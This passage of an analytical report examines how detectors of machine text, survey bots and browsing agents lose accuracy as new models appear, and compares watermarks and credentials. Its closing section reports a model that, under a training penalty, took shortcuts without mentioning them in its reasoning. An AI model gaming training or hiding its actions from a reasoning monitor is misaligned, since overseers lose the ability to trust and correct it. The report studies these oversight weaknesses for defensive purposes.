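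Small models may not be inherently hard to detect. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) regressed AUROC on the logarithm of model size within four families and found no significant effect in three (Qwen2, Mamba and RWKV). In EvoBench, Fast-DetectGPT did better on the smallest Llama models than on larger ones. The low scores in *LLMTrace* are therefore more likely due to the shortage of training examples than to model size.

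Even without this confound, the regression would not measure staleness, because the detectors had been trained on text from the same collection. It comes closer to measuring how much human and machine text still differ, and read that way, it gives no sign that the difference is shrinking. Tolstykh and colleagues also found that F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.10 for every 100 points of a generator's Chatbot Arena rating. This result has the same weakness, because the highly rated models were again the ones best represented in training.

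For commercial detectors, the only comparable figure comes from Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram 3.3.2. They ranked the 23 versions by release date and by the share of rewrites that Pangram missed, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.25. Unrelated rankings of 23 versions would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The test therefore found no statistically significant trend, but the approximate 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.6 doesn't rule out a fairly strong one.

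Pangram's updates make the correlation even harder to interpret. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram in September, after the company had fixed the failure on GPT-5.4 that Ren and colleagues found. The same test in April would have included that failure, and the correlation could have been higher.

The detector's own age may matter more than the generator's, as it did when Yuan and colleagues had chatbots judge one another's text.

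### The chance of a collapse at each release

Nakajima and Mizuno's retraining experiment suggests measuring decay per release instead of per year. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models were tested on 20 new versions and collapsed on two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. The count is two at any cut-off for collapse between 27% and 85% of rewrites caught.

Nakajima and Mizuno don't convert this count into a probability, but the calculation is short. Two collapses in 20 releases suggest a chance of 10% per release. If p is that chance, the probability of at least one collapse in k releases is

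1 − (1 − p)^k

If a detector's owner retrains it after every release and the chance of a collapse at each release is 10% (p = 0.1), the chance of at least one collapse is 47% over six releases and 52% over seven.

Twenty releases are too few to estimate p precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If p were 1.2%, two or more collapses in 20 releases would happen 2.5% of the time, and so would two or fewer if p were 31.7%.

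| Chance of collapse at one release | Chance of at least one in seven releases | Releases needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 8% | 56 |
| 10% | 52% | 7 |
| 31.7% | 93% | 2 |

Converted to a yearly figure, this risk would depend on how often companies release models, even if each release carried the same risk. The OpenAI versions in the experiment came out on 11 separate dates in the three years after GPT-4, six of them in the third year. At that recent pace, seven releases take about 14 months, and a 10% chance per release becomes a 47% chance per year. At the average pace of the whole period, seven releases take nearly two years.

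A collapse lasts only until someone retrains the detector. Suppose that takes 69 days, the time between GPT-5.4's release and Pangram's fix. If a company releases six models a year and each has a 10% chance of causing a collapse, there would be 0.6 collapses a year on average. The detector would then miss most text by the company's newest model for about 41 days a year.

How much this matters depends on how quickly authors adopt the new model. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) finds that models released before 2020 took three or four years to accumulate their scientific use, while those released after 2022 reach their peak within one to two. With faster adoption, more of the text would come from the new model before the detector was updated. This evidence is indirect because the paper studies models used as research tools, for tasks such as classifying documents, and people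 may switch writing assistants at a different speed.

The estimate assumes that releases are independent and equally likely to cause a collapse, and neither assumption holds well. The three GPT-5.6 versions share a date, June 23, 2026, and the detector tested on them had trained on the same earlier models each time. Counting them as one release gives two collapses in 18 releases, or 11%, with an interval from 1.4% to 34.7%. The three GPT-4o versions are also closely related, so the effective number of releases is probably even smaller.

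The more serious problem is that the risk may differ between releases. Judging by their names, four of the 20 releases (GPT-5, Llama 4, Muse-Glimmer and Qwen3) began a new generation, and both collapses were among these four. If collapses happened at random, both would fall in that group only about 3% of the time. It is therefore plausible that the risk is much higher than 10% for a new generation and much lower for a routine update. But the releases were grouped this way only after the results were known, which makes the 3% weaker evidence, and two collapses in four releases is compatible with a true chance anywhere from 7% to 93%.

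The chance of a collapse also depends as much on the detector and its training data as on the release. GPT-5.4 caused no collapse in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, although Pangram missed most of its text at first. By contrast, Tolstykh and colleagues removed all of Mistral's, DeepSeek's or Llama's models from a detector's training data and tested it on a model from the missing family. Its TPR at a false positive rate of 1% changed by less than two percentage points each time, but the training data still included other companies' models from the same period.

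*SnapJudge* reports two more recent cases, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its LaTeX detector caught 39.5% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before retraining and 78.9% afterwards. These cases don't belong in the count because the false positive rate was 200 times lower than Nakajima and Mizuno's and the kind of text was different, but they do show that large losses on new models continued after August 2026.

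### Steps or a slope

Of these descriptions, the chance of a collapse per release best fits the evidence on trained detectors, because detection losses did not consistently grow with the time between releases. GPT-4 Turbo came out 301 days after GPT-4, and Qwen3.5 303 days after Qwen3, yet detectors trained on earlier versions still caught more than 85% of each model's rewrites. Detection fell to 26.6% for GPT-5, which came out only 115 days after GPT-4.1. Muse-Glimmer followed the longest gap, 495 days, so time may have contributed to that collapse.

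Detectors that nobody updated also decay at such different rates that a single yearly figure would mislead their users. The one frozen at Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, a model almost two years newer, for a loss of six or seven points a year. The one frozen at GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of GPT-5's rewrites 26 months later, a loss of at least 45 points a year. Both detectors had the same design and learned from the same abstracts, with rewrites produced by the same prompts.

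Changes between versions explain these losses better than elapsed time does, since the link between vocabulary distance and failed detection barely weakened when Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted for time.

The case is weaker for zero-shot detectors. David's test of Binoculars is the longest series in which a zero-shot detector started out well, and most of the loss there also came in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But the series has only four OpenAI models, and more than a year separates those two. Testing intermediate versions might have shown a more gradual decline.

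The 10% figure is much less certain than the general pattern of steps, because it comes from two events, one detector design and one kind of text. It could reasonably prompt an editor to test a detector after every release and to be especially wary of a new generation of models. It would be a poor basis for deciding that a detector is safe for the next six releases.

### A study that could measure the rate

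Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment is a good template for a larger one. They identified each language model version by its dated name or the exact revision of its weights, and excluded names that a company redirects to newer models. They gave every version identical prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of thousands of human abstracts. EvoBench, by contrast, includes whichever model ChatGPT's web version used at the time, labeled only as the latest, so nobody can repeat that test with certainty or place it on a timeline.

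A larger study would need more companies, including Anthropic and Google, and several kinds of writing. It should start with models from before GPT-4, the period when David's series suggests that zero-shot detectors lost the most. Tolstykh and colleagues say that a clean test of the effect of release date would hold a generator's size and openness constant. That is possible for open families such as Qwen, whose developers publish model sizes. For closed models, the best substitute is to follow one product tier at a time, so that a small model is never compared with a large successor.

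At each release, the researchers would run four detectors on the same texts:

- one frozen at the start of the series
- one retrained on everything released before the new version
- one trained on the new version itself
- a zero-shot detector with its original scoring model

The staleness loss is the difference in score between the frozen detector and the one trained on the new version. The regularly retrained detector shows how much of that loss maintenance prevents. A steady decline in the scores of detectors trained on each new version would suggest that machine text is becoming harder to distinguish from human text. The study should include light editing as well as full rewrites, because scores near 100% on full rewrites could hide such a decline.

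Each trained detector should come in at least two designs, because the difficulty of detecting a generator can depend on the design. In *LLMTrace*, two designs' rankings of generators by difficulty matched only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Many human texts are also needed to set the threshold accurately. With 5,000, a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts has a true false positive rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. With 400, the range is several times wider.

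Malware detectors also go out of date, and *TESSERACT* (2024) scores them by Area Under Time, the area under a curve of performance plotted against time. A detector that stays perfect scores 1. The same measure could summarise the results for machine-text detectors. It uses every point in the series and makes detectors easy to compare over the same period, but it doesn't show the shape of the decline. A detector whose TPR falls steadily from 100% to 50% over a year scores 0.75, as does one that stays at 100% for six months and then drops to 50% overnight. The study would therefore have to publish the whole curve, along with a definition of collapse chosen before the results came in.

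The study would also take years. To estimate a risk of about 10% per release to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 140 independent releases. The three companies in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment had nine release dates between them in the year to August 9, 2026, so collecting the data at that pace would take more than 15 years. With ten companies making three releases a year each, it would take just under five years, provided that routine updates and new generations carried the same risk. If they don't, the study would have to estimate each risk separately, and new generations are much rarer.

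## Other oversight that relies on AI behaving unlike people

Websites try to tell automated visitors from people, survey companies try to screen out chatbots, and researchers estimate how much of the web is machine-written. Like text detectors, these efforts depend on unplanned differences between AI and people, such as AI using certain words more often or typing at an inhuman speed. A new model release can remove such a difference by accident.

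| What the oversight depends on | Examples | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental difference from people | Text detectors, bot and agent detection, survey screening, estimates of machine text on the web | The difference may change or vanish |
| A difference added on purpose | Watermarks | Little, provided the new model adds the same mark |
| A credential or a record | Signed agent identity, provenance records, logs | None, provided the operator signs and keeps records |
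| A judgement of whether an act is harmful | Fraud checks, malware scans, code review | The harm may take new forms or come in greater volume |

Only methods that depend on an accidental difference between AI and people are as prone to becoming outdated as text detectors. Watermarks and credentials fail mainly when somebody doesn't use them.

### Estimates of machine text on the web

To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, researchers run a detector on a sample of pages and count the flags. If s is the true share of machine-written pages, then

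measured share = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

If 30% of pages are machine-written and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector with a 95% true positive rate flags 29% of pages. If newer generators reduce the true positive rate to 60%, the detector flags only 19%, although the true share hasn't changed. The error can even reverse a trend. If the true share rises from 20% to 30% while the true positive rate falls from 95% to 60%, the measured share falls from 19.8% to 18.7%.

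Researchers who know both error rates can solve the equation for s:

s = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first example, the formula turns a measured share of 18.7% into the true 30% when it uses the correct TPR of 60%. With the outdated TPR of 95%, it gives 19%, so the correction barely changes the measured share.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction. Its researchers ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive, made between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

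The researchers could measure false positives on real web pages because pages from before 2022 contain almost no machine text. They had set their main detector, an open-weight model from Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks. It flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language, so an estimate that assumed the 1% rate would have been badly wrong.

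Nobody knows which recent pages are machine-written, so the true positive rate (TPR) had to come from labelled benchmarks. For the main detector, these consist largely of text by models from around 2023, because the researchers left out a newer collection on which the detector had trained. They were right to do so, since including that collection would have inflated the TPR on fully machine-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9%. But the 72.5% figure is for text from models about three years older than the newest pages.

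The statistical model lets the TPR shift once, after 2021, and then holds it constant. The size of the shift has a prior standard deviation of 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Starting from 72.5%, a shift of two standard deviations would bring the TPR to about 62% or 81%. A fall from 95% to 60% would be ten standard deviations, so the model gives such a fall almost no probability. The paper acknowledges that only this assumption, and nothing in the data, separates a change in the TPR from a change in the true share.

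If the detector misses more text from newer models, the true share is above 24%. A sharp drop in detection for one new model would matter less here than at a journal, because the web also holds years of text from older models. The estimate could also be too high. Pangram trained its open model on text by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models of that period, so it may detect their text better than the 2023 text used to measure its TPR. Some of the apparent acceleration since January 2025 could then come from the detector.

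Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran Pangram 3 on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The two estimates measure different things, since most pages on the web at any time are not new. The share also varies by language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts the August 2026 share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

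Dolezal and colleagues did not correct for detector errors, and they checked successive OpenAI models only up to GPT-4o. Still, an outdated detector is probably a small problem for them, because Pangram 3 came out more than six months after the last of the pages appeared. The company therefore had time to train it on the models that wrote them.

Other researchers could copy this arrangement deliberately. Archives keep old pages, so a team can publish a provisional estimate and scan the same pages again a year later with an updated detector. This works for historical estimates but not for journals, which can't wait a year to judge a manuscript. The team can also have each new model write web pages soon after its release and measure the detector's TPR on them.

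### Survey respondents

People who take surveys for money can finish faster if a chatbot writes their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on two crowdsourcing platforms in the summer of 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. These records suggested that fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a chatbot, though the researchers could not independently confirm who had. Their method looks for signs of a person moving text between windows, which an agent completing the whole survey by itself might not produce.

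Text detectors are little help against such agents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before chatbots and had an agent imitate individual respondents, answering question by question from a description of each person's style and interests. The best existing text detector in each setting had an average AUROC of 0.61. The best detectors had reached 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the survey, on answers that a model wrote from the question alone.

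The researchers then ignored the wording and measured each respondent's behaviour over the whole survey, including the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths varied, how closely answers matched their questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. In one survey, people typically answered 2 optional questions and agents answered 10. A score built from these measures raised the average AUROC to 0.75, using only five known human respondents as a reference and no machine examples.

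The score had an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 15.5% of agents, compared with 4.5% for the best text detectors. At that rate, it would remove about 16 agents and 9 people from a survey with 100 agents and 900 people.

Another approach is to choose questions that people and models answer differently. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases. One mentions a random number, 65, and then asks for the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Another asks how many different two-person committees a group of ten can form. They gave the questions to 914 people and 12 models, and trained a standard classifier on the answers alone, without using typing speed or writing style.

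This study tests whether a classifier trained on older models works on newer ones. In one version, the classifier was trained on nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5, and then tested on GPT-6 Astra, Claude 5.0 Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Test | AUROC | FPR when the classifier catches 95% of machine respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Each model or system left out of training in turn | 0.993 | 1.3% |
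| Trained on nine older models, tested on three newer ones | 0.991 | 1.8% |
| The same, without older models from the tested model's company | 0.99 | 2.6% |

There is no collapse here like the one at GPT-5, possibly because several of the questions have correct answers. For example, the number of possible committees is 45, and a newer model is at least as likely as an older one to calculate this, while many people will guess. If so, the difference between models and people comes partly from ability, which new releases rarely reduce, whereas text detectors rely on habits of style that change with each round of training.

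The result is encouraging, but three new models are a small sample, and the test covers only respondents who use a model to answer every question. Someone who answers the multiple-choice questions themselves and pastes in a chatbot's text for the open-ended ones would probably pass.

### Browsing agents

AI agents that operate a web browser can shop, fill in forms and post in forums. Detectors built for older bots often mistake them for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate human visitors from conventional bots, then tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four each classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added a third category for agents and included labelled agent sessions in the training data, detection was perfect in all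 30 training runs.

The same happened with the abstracts GPT-5 rewrote, where a detector without examples failed and one with examples succeeded. The perfect scores warrant some caution, because the human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms and read web pages. The classifier may have partly learned to tell apart the tasks or the recording methods.

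Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same tasks. They built a website where 56 students and seven commercial and open-source agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other with an F1 score of 0.999. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from bots, detected only one of the seven. The classifier had trained on all seven agents, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect agents released later.

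The software between the language model and the browser made the agents easy to recognise. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, and Manus left 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. Skyvern entered most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters, 10 milliseconds apart, as programmed in its source code. Choudhary and colleagues likewise traced their signal to Playwright, a program that many agents use to control browsers. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does.

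Agent detectors may therefore decay at different times from text detectors. A new language model in the same software should leave these traces almost unchanged, but a software update could remove them suddenly, even without a new model. This is a prediction, because neither study followed an agent through successive versions.

Agents also differ from people in ways that don't come from the browser software. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks the agents scored about as well as people. A classifier given only those scores had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. One given data on how each participant did the task, such as the order of clicks or the reaction to a loss, averaged 0.88. Three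 of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company with an obvious interest in the result.

AI agents differ in which human habits they lack. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four models through ten behavioural experiments in a browser and checked for patterns that people reliably show, such as remembering the start of a list best. The models reproduced some patterns but not others, and the results varied sharply between models and tasks. A check that relies on one model lacking a particular habit could easily fail on another model.

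### How far the comparison with text detectors goes

Retraining needs labelled samples, which are easy to get from a public agent. *FP-Agent* ran each agent 1,000 times. A run typically took less than three minutes, so most agents needed no more than about 50 hours, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. Nobody outside a company can collect samples from a model it hasn't released. Human samples are often harder to get. Text researchers can use abstracts from before ChatGPT, but a website built this year has no records of human use from before AI agents. Recruiting people online doesn't guarantee human data either. Dgani and colleagues admit that some of their 914 "human" respondents may have been using language models.

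Collecting many actions from one account should help detection, for the same reason that collecting many texts from one author does. If each psychological task separates people from agents with an AUROC of 0.88, averaging four tasks gives an AUROC of about 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread and independent errors. Real actions are less independent. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the open questions from their surveys, the AUROC of their behavioural score fell from 0.75 to 0.66. More answers therefore help, but detection was poor even with the full surveys.

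More data also can't correct a systematic error. Someone who fills in every form with a password manager pastes text every time, as several of the agents do. If a detector counts pasting as evidence of an agent, each visit will wrongly increase its estimated probability that this person is one.

The comparison is weakest when someone is trying to evade detection. Language models change their style between releases for reasons unrelated to detectors, so past releases give some evidence about the next one. But a person who earns money from fake survey responses can at any time change whatever the detector measures. The 10% chance of a collapse per release, which is uncertain even for ordinary text, does not apply to that case.

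But disguise doesn't always work. Dgani and colleagues tested the classifier on another researcher's system for impersonating survey respondents. The system invents a person with an age, income and political leaning, has o4-mini answer as that person, and keeps track of earlier answers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.983, even though it had not been trained on this system's output.

### Watermarks

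A watermark replaces the accidental difference with one the provider chooses. Google's SynthID-Text and the text watermark that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are examples. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method. SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to assign pseudorandom values to every token that could come next. It then draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the candidate with the higher value wins each match.

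A single match shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program draws two candidates. If they are different tokens, the winner has the value 1 unless both have 0, so the chance is 3/4. If both draws produce the same token, the chance stays at 1/2. With c as the probability that the draws match,

probability that the chosen token has the value 1 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

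Someone with the key can recompute the values and count the ones. Ordinary text should have about 50% ones. With c = 0.5, watermarked text should have 62.5%, and a test on 200 tokens would catch about 89% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. SynthID-Text uses many rounds, which makes the signal stronger than in this example.

The test doesn't become outdated the way a text detector does, because it looks for the key's pattern, which doesn't depend on the words a model tends to use. GPT-5's change of vocabulary would not have affected it. Changes in human writing have little effect either, because people choose words without knowing the key. This also lets a tester calculate the false positive rate in advance instead of collecting recent text that is certain to be human.

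The strength of the mark can still vary between versions. If a new model's next-word choices vary so little that the two draws match 90% of the time, only 52.5% of tokens will have the value 1, and the same test on 200 tokens will catch about 5% of texts. This could realistically happen because post-training tends to reduce variety, but the provider can measure the effect before release. Short texts and heavy editing also weaken the mark.

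Watermarking mainly requires cooperation from every provider, each of which has to add a mark and either share a way to test for it or run the tests itself. Muse-Glimmer, the model whose rewrites most often escaped older detectors, has open weights, so anyone can run it with software that adds no watermark. An unmarked text could therefore come from a person or from any model run this way.

European law now requires some of this cooperation. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. It doesn't prescribe a particular technique, such as watermarking. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament had agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2. On that timetable,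 the grace period has just ended.

The duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Human-written abstracts that AI has lightly edited, on which even up-to-date detectors performed worst, may therefore carry no mark. A person who has a chatbot write a whole abstract from a prompt would be easier to identify.

### Credentials and records

An agent can also identify itself. *FP-Agent* describes Web Bot Auth, a system in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests and the website checks the signature to confirm who operates the agent. The check works even if the agent moves the mouse exactly as a person would, and new language models don't affect it. But signing is voluntary, so a website can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

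In separate experiments, Xu and Malkin found that agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI, even without a signature, and refused to complete surveys meant for people. This behavior depends on how the companies trained the agents, so later versions could behave differently.

Credentials can also certify that a person wrote a text. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that open discussion online may eventually need cryptographic proof of human origin, similar to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed histories to media files. NeurIPS used a simpler record, asking authors for dated drafts. Such evidence doesn't depend on writing style, so new models can't make it outdated. However, a signed history can't show whether the person typing was copying from another screen.

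### Judging the act

A bank can block a transfer to a known fraudster without knowing whether a person or a program requested it. Malware scans and reviews of proposed software changes don't depend on that distinction either, so all of these checks keep working if AI comes to behave exactly like people.

These checks can also fail because a program can make many more attempts than a person. Suppose a check lets through one harmful attempt in 1,000. A person who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of succeeding, while a program that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. A more capable model may also find attacks that the check's designers never considered.

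Judging an act without asking who did it doesn't work when the act has to come from a person. A machine-written survey answer can be sensible, polite and identical to a real person's, and it is harmful only because no person holds the opinion. Surveys and student essays will therefore still need either a way to tell people from machines or a setting, such as a supervised room, where it is already clear that a person is doing the work.

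### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. The developers already know that a machine wrote it. Their monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is actually doing, which has little to do with whether it writes like a person.

Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a case in which this signal weakened. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but that didn't mean it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

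A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. An outdated text detector can mislead an editor in the same way, but for a different reason. The detector fails because it wasn't trained on the new style, and retraining it on fresh examples usually fixes it. In Google's case, training pressure had removed some of the evidence from the reasoning, and retraining a monitor can't recover it. Developers can preserve that evidence by keeping such penalties away from the reasoning, and they can test whether any is missing by independently checking the model's actions for shortcuts that the reasoning omits.
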